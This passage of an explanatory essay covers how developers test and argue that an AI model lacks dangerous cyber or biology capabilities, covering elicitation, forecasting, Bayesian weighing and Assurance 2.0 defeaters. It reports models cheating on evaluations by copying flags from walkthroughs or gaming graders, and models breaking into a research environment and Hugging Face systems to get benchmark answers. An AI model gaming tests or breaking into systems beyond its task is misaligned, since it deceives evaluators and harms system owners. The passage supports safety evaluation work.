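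The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for compliance, which brought its refusals of unsafe requests close to zero. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, with a command line and a browser. They then compared it with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level.

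On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. After the training, the score on professional-level cybersecurity challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Three other methods of improving the cybersecurity results each added four percentage points or less.

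Wallace and colleagues also estimated the effect of repeated attempts. They extended a curve fitted to their results and calculated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought this many attempts could be practical for a well-funded attacker searching published code for flaws, but would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

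The study is a much more serious attempt at an upper bound than a test of the released model, which would have scored zero on one biology test by refusing to answer. But Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why their results may understate the model's maximum capability. Their training set contained no real, previously unknown flaws. Their scaffold was simple, and other researchers had got better results by dividing work among several copies of a model. They also did not restore the biological data that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training.

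When it failed the cyber tasks, the model had often misjudged time limits on its tools, wasted time on slow commands, or abandoned a promising approach too early. A better scaffold might fix some of these problems, so the zero on the network attacks is weaker evidence of an upper limit than the size of the assumed budget suggests.

The conclusion is also relative to o3, so it depends on OpenAI having been right to place o3 below the High level and on the tests ranking the two models in the right order of danger. The bound would be disproved if someone downloaded gpt-oss and, for $1 million or less, trained it to find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems. Success with better scaffolds published years later would count too, because the same weights will still be available. A solved network attack would be less decisive because, although it would beat o3's score of zero, o3 might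 also have solved it with the same extra work.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

A developer that is confident in its elicitation may still worry that a larger set of queries would include a worse one than any it tested. Jones and colleagues forecast this risk from a small set of queries. For each query, they measure the probability p of a harmful output and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). They then plot each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. In the extreme tail, the points should fall close to a straight line, and extending that line predicts the score of the worst query in a larger set.

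Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harm, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. If p is the worst query's chance, −log p has shrunk by a third, and under this rule it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The worst of 10,000 queries would then have about a one-in-460 chance, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 60. The developer might not have seen any harmful output in its tests.

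Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the set sizes they tried, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the extreme ones, underestimated it 72% of the time.

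An estimate that is too low a third of the time can serve as an upper bound only if a developer adds an allowance for error, and Jones and colleagues left calculating such uncertainties to later work. The method also takes more effort for exploits than for chemistry. The researchers could usually calculate the probability of one fixed sentence directly, but many different programs can exploit the same flaw, so a developer would have to sample hundreds of responses to each prompt and test them. In a smaller experiment of that kind, with keywords in place of exploits, the forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

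The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. A forecast that none of the next 100,000 prompts of a certain kind will succeed more than 1% of the time would be wrong if one of the first 5,000 succeeded half the time. But an attacker who studies each failure and rewrites the prompt no longer draws from that source. If such an attacker got a working exploit, the forecast could still be correct for the prompts it covered, but it would give the developer no bound for that attacker.

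## Checking whether the positive report is sound

A working exploit would disprove most of the upper limits a developer might claim for the model's abilities, if the model wrote it and the task was as hard as the report describes. But tests produce false successes as well as false failures. In the running case, the outside team reported one success in 1,000 attempts, and models have passed some cyber tests without the relevant skill at a higher rate than that.

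### Passing a test without the capability

In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, searched the logs of its past tests for models that had passed in unintended ways. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, call this cheating even if the model broke no explicit rule, because the test no longer measures the intended skill. They distinguish solution contamination, in which the model finds information that gives away the answer and that it would not have in the real situation, from grader gaming, in which it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task.

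Cybench is a set of 40 capture-the-flag exercises from past competitions, and people have posted solutions to many of them online. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 passed by finding the answer on the web, and one in which o3 did. In one of the GPT-5 cases, the model downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for the letters that begin every flag in that competition, and submitted what it found. Some models also found a flag that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file.

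At least 0.3% of the Cybench runs were false successes of this kind. At that rate, 1,000 attempts would produce three on average, with a 95% chance of at least one. The outside team reported one success. The rate would be much lower if the team's model had no internet access or the flaw was unpublished, so the developer needs to check whether either was true before it accepts or dismisses the exploit.

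A model can also reproduce an answer it saw in training. This is harder to spot because the log contains no search, only a correct answer with suspiciously little work before it.

Grader gaming was more common. In CVE-Bench, the model must exploit a known flaw to cause a particular effect on a server, such as making it stop responding. In at least 4.8% of runs on CAISI's version, the model caused the effect without exploiting the flaw. One task called for a specially formatted request that would send the server into an endless loop. GPT-4o instead kept sending the server random data until it stopped responding, and the scoring software recorded a success.

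According to The Decoder, AISI found in 2026 that every leading model it tested tried to cheat in cyber evaluations, at rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI saw no clear link between cheating and capability, but in an earlier experiment cited in CAISI's *Background*, more capable models generally cheated more. That experiment used impossible versions of common tests, which a model could pass only by cheating. Whether or not cheating rises with capability, a reviewer has no reason to assume that a particular model passed honestly.

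Kirgis and colleagues argue that a success has to be repeatable after a small change in the setting, because a test is supposed to predict what a model will do elsewhere. They are replying to people who object that "a win is a win", since finding a shortcut is itself a capability.

The flood of random data might also take down a real server, so it is some evidence that the model could disrupt systems in a crude way. But a flag copied from a walkthrough is no evidence that the model could exploit a flaw nobody has written about.

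An incident in July 2026 shows why a reviewer should not simply delete a cheating run. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing models on a cyber benchmark when the models exploited weaknesses in the company's research environment and in the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers. The result was worthless as a measure of the benchmark's own tasks, but it was much stronger evidence than a pass would have been that the models could break into real systems, and nobody had set out to elicit it.

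An accurate report can also mean less than it seems to. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that software maintainers would have rejected half of the solutions that passed SWE-Bench. The task may be easier than the real one, as with the programs in the Naptime tests that had an unintended easy way to crash. Or the report may credit the wrong model, because the scaffold passed the hard steps to a stronger model or the provider changed the model without changing its name.

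### Reading the log and counting the attempts

The developer should start with records that already exist, which are cheap to check, and pay for new experiments only if the report survives.

The outside team should share the full log of its successful run. Kirgis and colleagues recommend including every instruction the model received, each step it took, with its reasoning and the output of its tools, and the grader's decision. The log should also identify the exact model that produced each response. Hamin and Edelman had so many logs that they used a language model to search them, then had people confirm each success it flagged. When there is only one success, people can read the whole log themselves.

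Reviewers should look for web searches about the flaw, files from outside the task, and a correct answer that appears without the work needed to reach it. A failed attempt to cheat does not discredit the result. Every model that CAISI checked on Cybench tried at least once to guess a flag from clues in the task description, and none ever guessed correctly. In other cases, models edited their own copy of a vulnerable program to make it easier to attack, which had no effect on the real target. Reviewers have to decide whether the final exploit depended on the shortcut.

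The team should also list every attempt, including abandoned campaigns and attempts on other flaws. If it made another 9,000 unsuccessful attempts on similar flaws, the success rate is nearer one in 10,000 than one in 1,000. The count matters even more if luck can produce a pass. If a random guess passes a test once in 500 tries, a model with no skill has an 86% chance of passing at least once in 1,000 attempts. A working exploit is far too complex to guess, so for exploits the count mainly affects the estimated rate.

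### Looking for human help

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives an unusually full record of what people contributed to a result. AES is the most widely used cipher of its type, and its 128-bit version scrambles data in ten rounds. Cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to learn how secure the full cipher is. Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on the seven-round version that is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one.

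At first Claude would not seriously try, because it thought such a well-studied cipher had nothing easy left to find. A researcher replied that models tend to think the problem is impossible and need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote its own scaffold to search for new ideas. The researcher suggested the seven-round target and, over the next three days, sent three substantive messages, none of which contained any cryptography. In them, the researcher told Claude to look for new attacks, to stop trying to switch to another cipher, and to aim for hard findings.

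The researcher therefore supplied the target, the original scaffold and the persistence, while the mathematical idea came from the model. Anthropic published the model's reasoning from the session where the idea appeared, so outsiders can check where it came from. Someone with no training in cryptography could have written the messages, but might not have been able to build the scaffold. The work cost about $100,000, far more than the data analyst's $1,000.

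The developer in the running case can likewise check which of the outside team's messages the attacker described in its claim could have written. If a security specialist pointed the model to the decisive memory error, the team should return to that point in the run, leave out the hint and try again. If the model then fails repeatedly, the exploit still shows what a specialist and the model can do together, but it no longer counts against a claim about beginners.

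### Repeating the result on a new task

Running the exploit again shows only whether the code works. To confirm that the model can write such exploits, a second team has to run the model itself. If the model succeeds in one of every 1,000 attempts on average, the team would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. Stopping after 1,000 attempts without a success would give only weak evidence against the first report.

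Evaluators can also restart the model from a point just before the decisive step in the successful run and count how often it takes that step, which takes less compute than repeating the whole run. If it does so in 20 of 100 restarts, the original success was probably not a fluke or a mistake in the records. The restarts would not measure how often the model reaches that point unaided.

The second team should build its own test environment. On CVE-Bench, several models found loopholes in the same tasks, so teams that share a faulty environment could all report the same false success.

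A fresh task guards against more kinds of error than a rerun does. The testers choose a comparable flaw that nobody has published and cut off internet access, so the model can't look up or remember the answer. CAISI cites a finding by the testing company Scale AI that models' performance fell by about 15% when it blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks. If the model in the running case can reliably reproduce the exploit for the original flaw but never succeeds on similar new ones, it probably already knew the answer. If it rarely succeeds on either, the testers will need thousands of attempts to tell whether its success rates differ.

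### Results that anyone can check

Doctors have a similar problem when one patient falls ill after taking a drug. They generally regard a single report as poor evidence and look for confirmation in larger studies. But Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, argue that some individual cases are convincing without further confirmation. They describe four kinds:

- Doctors find the drug itself in the damaged tissue, as when a urinary stone consists mostly of the drug.
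- The injury has a location or pattern that points to the drug, such as mouth ulcers where a patient applied aspirin.
- A physical test reproduces the damage, for example by exposing skin to the drug and to ultraviolet light, with proper controls.
- The patient has an infection, and the organism matches the one in a live vaccine or a contaminated batch.

In the first kind of case, the drug can still be an "innocent bystander". A stone made almost entirely of the drug triamterene is definitive evidence that the drug caused it, but a stone with only a trace may have formed for other reasons and picked up the drug later. Aronson and Hauben also point out that even a definitive case does not show how large the risk is. Estimating the risk requires separate data on many patients.

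Anthropic's attack on HAWK is a comparable case in cryptography. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, in which the owner of a secret key signs messages and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. It was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview, working with a researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, took about 60 hours to find, develop and verify a faster way to recover the secret key from the public one.

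Straznickas and Weis (2026) describe the attack in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*. They used the official software to generate two public keys for HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, and recovered a working secret key for each in a few hours on one server. They then signed messages with the recovered keys, and the official software accepted the signatures. Since the software generates keys at random, the secret keys could not have been in the model's training data or on the internet.

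Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and announced it on 28 July. According to the Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026), an outside cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement. NIST, the US standards institute that runs the competition, now lists the scheme as withdrawn.

The recovered keys directly prove only that the attack works on HAWK-256. For the larger HAWK-512, the attack lowers the estimated number of basic operations needed to recover a key from 2^150 to 2^108, which is still far too many to carry out. The claim about larger versions therefore depends on a mathematical proof. The program that recovered the keys also used some faster steps that the proof does not cover, so its success does not confirm every part of the proof.

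A recovered key also doesn't show who found the attack. Anthropic describes the researcher's contribution as mostly project management. Straznickas and Weis are more cautious, calling most of the mathematical discoveries "AI-assisted" and saying that they mainly directed, organised and verified the work. The attack also builds on published methods, and they thank HAWK's designers for helping them credit these properly. Determining whether the model could have done the work alone would require reading the logs.

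A month earlier, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) had described a different attack in *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*. It would recover a key quickly if four mathematical assumptions held, but they had not yet tested these and did not claim to have broken HAWK. Within days, after discussions with other experts, they acknowledged a mistake in the fourth assumption and said the method appeared to be much slower than they had thought. They had not recovered a key, so other people could check the attack only by working through the argument.

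Mythos Preview's attack on AES also can't be tested by running it, because it requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing. The model found the improved attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. By contrast, the model's attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, takes less than an hour on a desktop computer, so anyone can pick a random key and see whether the attack finds it. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) describes another result that is hard to test directly, a theoretical quantum attack that leaves the current standards secure.

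### Claims that need a comparison

The last check is to find out what people could have done without the model. This matters a great deal for a claim about uplift, but little for a claim that the model cannot write an exploit, because a genuine exploit refutes that claim even if a person could have written it too.

Suppose someone with no training in biology completes a difficult laboratory procedure with a model's help. Others can confirm that the procedure worked, but not that the person would have failed with only a textbook and a search engine. The model may be an "innocent bystander", in Aronson and Hauben's terms, meaning that it was present but did not cause the success.

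If 30% of similar people would have succeeded without the model, one success with it is at most 3.3 times as likely if the model helps as if it doesn't, even if the model makes success certain. If only one in 1,000 would have succeeded, that ratio could be as high as 1,000. A single success can therefore be strong evidence of uplift, but only when researchers already have a good measurement of how often similar people succeed without the model.

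A randomised trial provides that measurement, as long as the beginners with and without the model have the same time and other resources. Researchers can use a harmless procedure that requires the same skills. If 8 of 20 people succeed with the model and 2 of 20 without it, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favour about 3% of the time. Whoever marks the results should not know who had the model, for the same reason that Aronson and Hauben value blinding when doctors give a patient a suspect drug again.

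### False alarms from many testers

The false-alarm probability is the chance that a positive report appears even though the model lacks the capability. It may be very low for one careful team, but once a model is public, thousands of people may test it, and any of them can make a mistake. If each of m testers independently has a probability f of reporting a false success, the chance of at least one false report is 1 − (1 − f)^m.

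| Number of testers | f = 0.01% | f = 0.1% | f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 99.996% |

If 1,000 testers each have a 0.1% false-alarm rate, there is a 63% chance that at least one will report a capability the model does not have. The developer may never learn how many people tried, because testers who find nothing seldom publish. The developer should therefore treat an unchecked report from the internet differently from the same report by a team it appointed in advance, even if both teams are equally careful. The chance of a false alarm also affects how much the report should count against the developer's 300 failures.

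Asking a second team to check each report greatly reduces the risk of accepting a false one if the two teams' errors are independent. Suppose the second team also has a 0.1% chance of wrongly confirming a success. The chance of accepting at least one false report from the 1,000 testers then falls from 63% to about 0.1%. But if both teams use the same faulty environment, the second may repeat the first team's mistake almost every time, and the chance stays close to 63%. This is another reason to insist on a separate environment and a fresh task.

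The number of testers matters much less when anyone can check the result directly. A thousand people could have claimed to have broken HAWK-256, but the official software would have accepted signatures only from those who had recovered a working key.

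## Deciding whether the positive report outweighs the earlier negatives

Most results are harder to check than a HAWK signature. Suppose the outside team in the running case has shared its log and the exploit works. But nobody has repeated the success on a fresh flaw, and a gap in the log means a team member could have supplied a hint. With 300 failures and one partly checked success, the developer must decide whether it can still rely on its claim.

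It could take one of three positions:

- An unanswered report defeats the claim outright, however many tests came out negative. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, come closest to this view. Assurance 2.0 is a strict method for building and judging safety cases.
- The report is one piece of evidence among others, and the developer should weigh it by probability. Kaur takes this approach.
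- The report shifts the burden of proof, and the claim falls unless the developer can rebut the report. Nobody in the literature on safety cases seems to defend this position by name.

In a safety case the developer has the burden of proof from the start, so a report can shift it only after a reviewer has accepted the case. After that, the burden-shifting rule works much like Assurance 2.0, where a challenged claim stays "unsupported" until someone refutes the challenge. The main difference is that a court would normally want some evidence before making the other side answer, while in Assurance 2.0 a doubt without evidence is enough to suspend a claim.

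The decision also depends on the standard of proof. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) describes Carneades, a program that records disputed arguments and offers several standards. Under "preponderance of the evidence", a claim survives if an accepted argument for it outweighs every accepted argument against it, so 300 failures could outweigh a weak report. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, wants a stricter standard for safety, under which every objection must be answered.

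### What the report attacks

*Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) divides defeaters into three kinds and illustrates them with the argument "Harry was born in Bermuda, so Harry is a British citizen."

| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Harry's case | The running case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Harry renounced his citizenship | The model wrote a working exploit |
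| Undercutting | The step from the evidence to the claim | Harry's parents were foreigners who had not settled in Bermuda | The tests left out a debugger that an attacker would have |
| Undermining | The evidence | Harry was born in London | The scoring software missed working exploits |

If Harry renounced his citizenship, the conclusion that he is a citizen is false. If his parents were foreigners, his birthplace doesn't make him a citizen, but he may have become one later by living in Britain. If he was born in London, the evidence about his birthplace is wrong, but he may well be a citizen. Undercutting defeaters, like his parents' nationality, and undermining defeaters, like his birth in London, remove the support for a claim without showing that it is false.

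The same exploit can rebut one claim and undercut another. It rebuts the claim that no method will work, but not the claim about a data analyst with $1,000. It still undercuts the claim about the analyst if the team succeeded by adding a cheap, public tool that the developer had left out, because 300 failures without the tool are weak evidence about an analyst who has it. The developer therefore can't dismiss the report just by pointing out that the team had more resources.

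A positive report can weaken the earlier negative results even after it turns out to be false. Suppose reviewers find that the model copied its exploit from a website, but while checking they also discover that the developer's software never ran the code the model wrote. The rebutting defeater is gone, but the software fault is an undermining defeater.

Rushby distinguishes two ways test evidence can fall short. "Graduated" defeat comes from having too little of something, such as attempts or hours of review, and testers can manage it by doing more. In "noetic" defeat, something is wrong or missing, so the evidence has no value. Rushby's examples are a faulty method of telling success from failure and tests of a different version from the one in use. The developer can answer the objection that it made only 300 attempts by making more, but more attempts won't fix broken scoring software.

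### What Assurance 2.0 requires

Assurance 2.0 gives each claim one of three values: true, false or unsupported. Bloomfield and colleagues set out what happens when someone attaches a defeater to a claim:

1. The claim becomes unsupported at once, even if nobody has investigated the defeater and other evidence favours the claim.
2. If an investigation refutes the defeater, the claim returns to the value it had before.
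3. If an investigation confirms the defeater, the claim normally stays unsupported, and the developer has to change the argument or the system.
4. If the confirmed defeater is the exact negation of the claim, the claim becomes false.

The claims that depend on it also lose their support, but this does not show that they are false. Suppose a safety case contains the step "If the model cannot write exploits, releasing it is safe." If the model turns out to be able to write exploits, release could still be safe, because other safeguards might be enough. Concluding that release is unsafe would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent. The developer does, however, need a new argument that release is safe.

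Bloomfield and Rushby do not expect anyone to draw conclusions from a case with unresolved defeaters. But they allow a developer to accept a doubt as a "residual risk" if the likelihood of harm multiplied by its severity is insignificant, and if the developer does so consciously and records the decision. Barrett and colleagues point out that Assurance 2.0 does not appear to provide a method for assessing that risk. An unconfirmed report of a crude exploit for an obsolete program might qualify as a residual risk, but a working exploit for a widely used browser would be hard to accept.

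Rushby takes the standard behind these rules from epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge. A belief is indefeasible if nobody can imagine new information that would make them give it up. Any such information, called a defeater, must therefore itself be defeated. In a standard example, we see someone who looks just like Tom Grabit steal a book from a library. Tom's mother says that he is away and has an identical twin, which would defeat our belief that Tom is the thief. But she has dementia and there is no twin, so her statement is defeated in turn. In the running case, proof that the model copied its exploit would likewise defeat the outside team's report.

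The standard is very hard to meet for AI. Rushby writes that assurance depends on considering every possible contingency, so people must be able to know and list the possibilities. He recognises that machine learning challenges this because its internal structure is opaque, but he thinks the approach could survive if developers gathered some of the evidence while the system is running. Bloomfield and Rushby add that assuring an AI system after it has been built may be infeasible, because it lacks a design that would give reasons to believe claims about it.

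The claim that no method will work was never indefeasible, even before the outside team's report, because anyone can imagine a better prompt or tool. A claim limited to particular attackers, tools and dates comes closer to meeting that standard. For AI, the standard is more useful as a rule for handling specific objections than as a test that a whole claim of inability could pass.

### Counting doubts

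A developer might try to measure its confidence by counting the doubts it has removed. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein argue in *Eliminative Induction* that a successful test matters only for the reasons for doubt, or "defeaters", that it eliminates. If a developer has identified eight defeaters and eliminated seven, its confidence is "7 out of 8". This records how many defeaters the developer has identified and how many it has eliminated, and is not a fraction that can be converted to 87.5%.

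The count of defeaters doesn't show how serious the remaining doubt is. The eighth defeater could be a missing signature on a form or a working exploit. The count also depends on how the developer arranges the argument. In an example from the 2012 report by Goodenough and colleagues, the same test of a small program scores 3 out of 4 if the testers count blocks of code, but 1 out of 2 if they count routes through it. Goodenough and colleagues accept that a better measure should account for how likely or important each defeater is. Probabilities can account for likelihood, but nobody knows their exact values.

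### Bayes' rule in the running case

Bayes' rule shows how evidence should change a probability. It is simplest with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25, or one to four. The rule is then:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Here the likelihood ratio compares a model that has the capability with one that lacks it.

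Suppose reviewers start with even odds (1:1) that the model has the capability. They estimate that each of the developer's three campaigns would detect the capability 60% of the time in a model that has it and never in a model that lacks it. A negative result from one campaign then has a 40% chance of occurring if the model has the capability and is certain if it doesn't, so each negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.4.

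If the campaigns are independent, then after all three the odds that the model has the capability are 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, a probability of about 6%.

If the outside team's report would be ten times as probable if the model is capable as if it is not, the report raises the odds to 0.64 and the probability to 39%. If it would be 500 times as probable, the odds rise to 32 and the probability to 97%.

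| Evidence | Campaigns independent | Campaigns share one flaw and count as one |
|---|---|---|
| Three failed campaigns | 6% | 29% |
| With a report of ratio 10 | 39% | 80% |
| With a report of ratio 500 | 97% | 99.5% |

The strong report is decisive whether or not the negative campaigns were independent of each other. With the weaker report, the answer depends mainly on whether they were. If they all lacked the same debugger, the second and third added no evidence, and the weaker report makes the capability probable.

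Reviewers may not know whether the campaigns shared a flaw. If they put the chance at 50%, all three campaigns would have a 23% chance of missing a capable model, halfway between 6.4% (no shared flaw) and 40% (a shared flaw). With the weaker report, the probability that the model is capable is then 70%. Even a 10% chance of a shared flaw would raise that probability from 39% to 49%. The developer should therefore find out what its own campaigns had in common before arguing about the outside team's credibility.

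The 60% detection rate needs just as much scrutiny. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, as the outside team's record suggests, a campaign of 100 independent attempts would detect the capability only about 10% of the time. Three campaigns that found nothing would then lower the probability that the model has the capability from 50% to 43%, and the weaker report would raise it to 88%. A developer that wants to use 60% should show that its campaigns detect the capability 60% of the time in positive controls that also succeed about once in 1,000 attempts.

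The starting probability also matters. If reviewers had good reason to begin at 10%, perhaps because much stronger models had only recently acquired the capability, the weaker report would leave the probability at about 7%, while the stronger one would still raise it to 78%.

### How Assurance 2.0 uses likelihoods

Assurance 2.0 and the probabilistic approach differ less than they seem to. Rushby treats the steps of an argument as logic, but weighs the evidence it rests on by comparing how probable that evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. One measure he recommends is the first probability minus the second, divided by their sum. It runs from +1 for evidence that strongly supports the claim to −1 for evidence that strongly contradicts it.

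The three independent failures give the claim that the model lacks the capability a score of +0.88. Adding the weaker report lowers the score to +0.22, and adding the stronger one instead lowers it to −0.94. Bloomfield and colleagues treat a claim as true if its score is strongly positive, unsupported if it is near zero and false if it is strongly negative. They leave the exact cut-offs to judgement, but it would be reasonable to call this claim true before either report, unsupported after the weaker one and false after the stronger one.

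The approaches still differ on weak doubts. A report with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 would hardly change the probability, but in Assurance 2.0, attaching it to the claim as a defeater would suspend the claim until somebody answered the defeater.

### The strength of a reproduced success

To use Bayes' rule, reviewers need a likelihood ratio for the report. Kaur gives the ratio for a reproduced success as 1/ε, where ε is the probability that the procedure would produce a false success. The ratio is 10 when ε is 10% and 500 when ε is 0.2%.

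The full ratio is s/ε, where s is the probability that the reproduction would succeed if the model had the capability. Kaur's formula implicitly assumes that s is 1, which is reasonable for a model that succeeds on most attempts but not for one that rarely succeeds, like the model in the running case.

If the model's true success rate is one in 1,000, a second team that makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of seeing a success. With a false-alarm probability of 0.2%, the likelihood ratio for a success would be about 316 instead of 500. If the team makes only 100 attempts, its chance of seeing a success is less than 10%, and the ratio drops to about 48. A success in those 100 attempts would raise the probability from the 6% that remained after three independent failures to 75%, compared with 97% for a ratio of 500.

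The same reasoning applies to a failed reproduction. A capable model would fail all 1,000 attempts about 37% of the time, so the failure reduces the odds that the model is capable by a factor of about 2.7. If the original report had a ratio of 10, a ratio of about 3.7 remains, so the developer can't dismiss the first report just because a second team could not repeat it.

The false-alarm probability has to cover everyone who might have reported a success. If 1,000 testers together have a 63% chance of producing at least one false report, then a report from at least one of them has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.6. After the three independent failures, that ratio raises the probability from 6% to only 9%. A report from one tester chosen in advance, with a false-alarm probability of 0.1%, could have a ratio of 1,000. Checking the log can greatly increase the ratio, because a real success is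 much more likely to pass the check than a false one.

Kaur warns that this ratio can't validly be compared with the one for a clean benchmark, which compares two harm rates. Comparing them can make a reproduced success appear eighteen times as informative. In the running case, every ratio compares the same two possibilities, so the developer can multiply them.

### Setting the threshold by cost

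Even with the correct probability that the model is unsafe, the developer must compare the losses from the two possible mistakes before deciding whether to release it. Kaur derives a threshold from these losses. Let L be the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay. The developer should release the model only if the odds that it is unsafe are no higher than 1/L.

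Suppose for simplicity that the model in the running example is unsafe to release if it has the capability. After three independent failures, the odds that it does are 0.064, so release is justified only if an unsafe release would do no more than about 16 times as much harm as a needless delay. A regulator who put L at 100 would require odds of 0.01 or lower, so the three campaigns would not have been enough even before the outside team's report. That regulator would have needed six independent failures, since five give odds of 0.0102, just above the limit.

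If L is 10, the three campaigns justify release, because the odds that the model has the capability are 0.064, which is below 0.1. Any report with a ratio above 1.6 reverses that decision. After the report of ratio 10, there is a 61% chance that the model lacks the capability, but the developer should still hold the release, because the decision also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be.

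In such a case the probabilistic approach leads to the same action as Assurance 2.0, but for a different reason. But if a delay would do almost as much harm as an unsafe release, perhaps because defenders urgently need the model to repair a serious flaw, the developer might reasonably release it under the probabilistic approach despite a weak report. Under Assurance 2.0, the developer still could not call the claim supported.

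The threshold also depends on the kind of delay. Pausing for a week to read logs usually costs much less than cancelling a product, so L is higher for the pause. A developer should therefore be willing to pause on weaker evidence than it would need to abandon the model.

The damage from an attack that has never happened is hard to estimate. The developer loses revenue during a delay, while other people may bear most of the damage from an attack, so a developer that counts only its own losses will set L too low. A regulator or an outside reviewer is better placed to choose L, and should do so before anyone sees the test results.

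### From one claim to the whole safety case

The inability claim is usually one of many that must all be true. Barrett and colleagues found that 95% confidence in a seven-part fragment of the cyber template requires about 99.3% confidence in each part. The fragment supports the claim that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days.

Barrett and colleagues also tried illustrative probabilities between 60% and 90%. Multiplying them gave about 17% confidence in the fragment. A more cautious method, the "sum of doubts", adds up how far each probability falls short of 100% and subtracts the total from 100%. The doubts came to 150%, so the result was below zero, which they counted as no confidence.

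If the inability claim in the running case were one of seven independent parts, and the developer had 99.3% confidence in each of the other six, three independent failures would leave 94% confidence in the inability claim and about 90% in the whole argument, already below the required 95%. A positive report with a likelihood ratio of 10 would then reduce confidence in the whole argument to about 58%. A report that is probably false can therefore greatly weaken a safety case that has no other line of defence. The loss could be much smaller if the developer also has safeguards that would work even if the model had the capability, because the conclusion would no longer require every part to be true.

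Multiplying also perversely gives a developer a lower score for dividing its argument into more steps and admitting some doubt about each than for hiding the same doubts inside a single step. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their method treats the parts as independent and equally important. They do not regard the resulting number as a reliable measure of safety.

Barrett and colleagues also estimated the chance that each of eight defeaters in the template would turn out to be justified:

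| Defeater | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% |
| Developers have an incentive not to shut the system down | 67% |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Evaluators under pressure may choose biased tasks | 66% |
| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68% |
| Developers have limited sight of improvements others make to the model | 62% |
| Attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% |
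| Models scheme and get round fine-tuning | 19% |

If these estimates were right and the defeaters were independent, the chance that none was justified would be about one in 3,700. But the template was an early outline, and Barrett and colleagues expected further work to deal with most of the doubts.

The estimates came from a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each playing an expert such as an economist or a policy analyst. The panel answered in up to five rounds and received a summary of the earlier answers after each round. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, it was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often the events actually happened.

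This is weak support for the figures in the table. A Metaculus question has a definite answer by a certain date, but a claim like "combined scores miss real capabilities" has no recorded outcome to check against. Repeating the whole exercise ten times changed most estimates by only four to seven points, but copies of the same model would be expected to agree, and they could all be wrong for the same reason. The model's training data also ended in October 2023, before most of the experiments on sandbagging and elicitation. A newer model would have more recent training data, but 50 copies of it would still not be 50 independent experts. Barrett and colleagues suggest adding human experts to the panel.

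Reviewers would do better to estimate the false-alarm probability for the outside team's report from past cases. They could check 200 earlier successes on similar tests and count how many were false. They would also need to know how many attempts produced those successes, because the share of successes that are false differs from the chance that a test of an incapable model produces a false success.

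### False alarms as a way to obstruct

A critic of Assurance 2.0 could object that it gives too much power to anyone who wants to delay a product. If a doubt without evidence is enough to suspend a claim, a competitor could raise a new doubt every week.

Rushby replies that a good safety case makes nuisance objections easier to dismiss. The developer has already considered the credible objections and recorded its answers, so it can reject a repeated one by pointing to the record. Rushby also wants engineers to check whether a proposed defeater is relevant before they spend much time on it.

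This works well for objections such as "Perhaps you used the wrong version." It works less well for a fabricated log, which may be new, relevant and slow to check. The developer could reasonably require every report to include the exact model version, the full log and the exploit itself before suspending the claim. The developer would also need to let a trusted third party receive material that is too dangerous to publish, or the requirement would prevent honest testers from reporting what they found.

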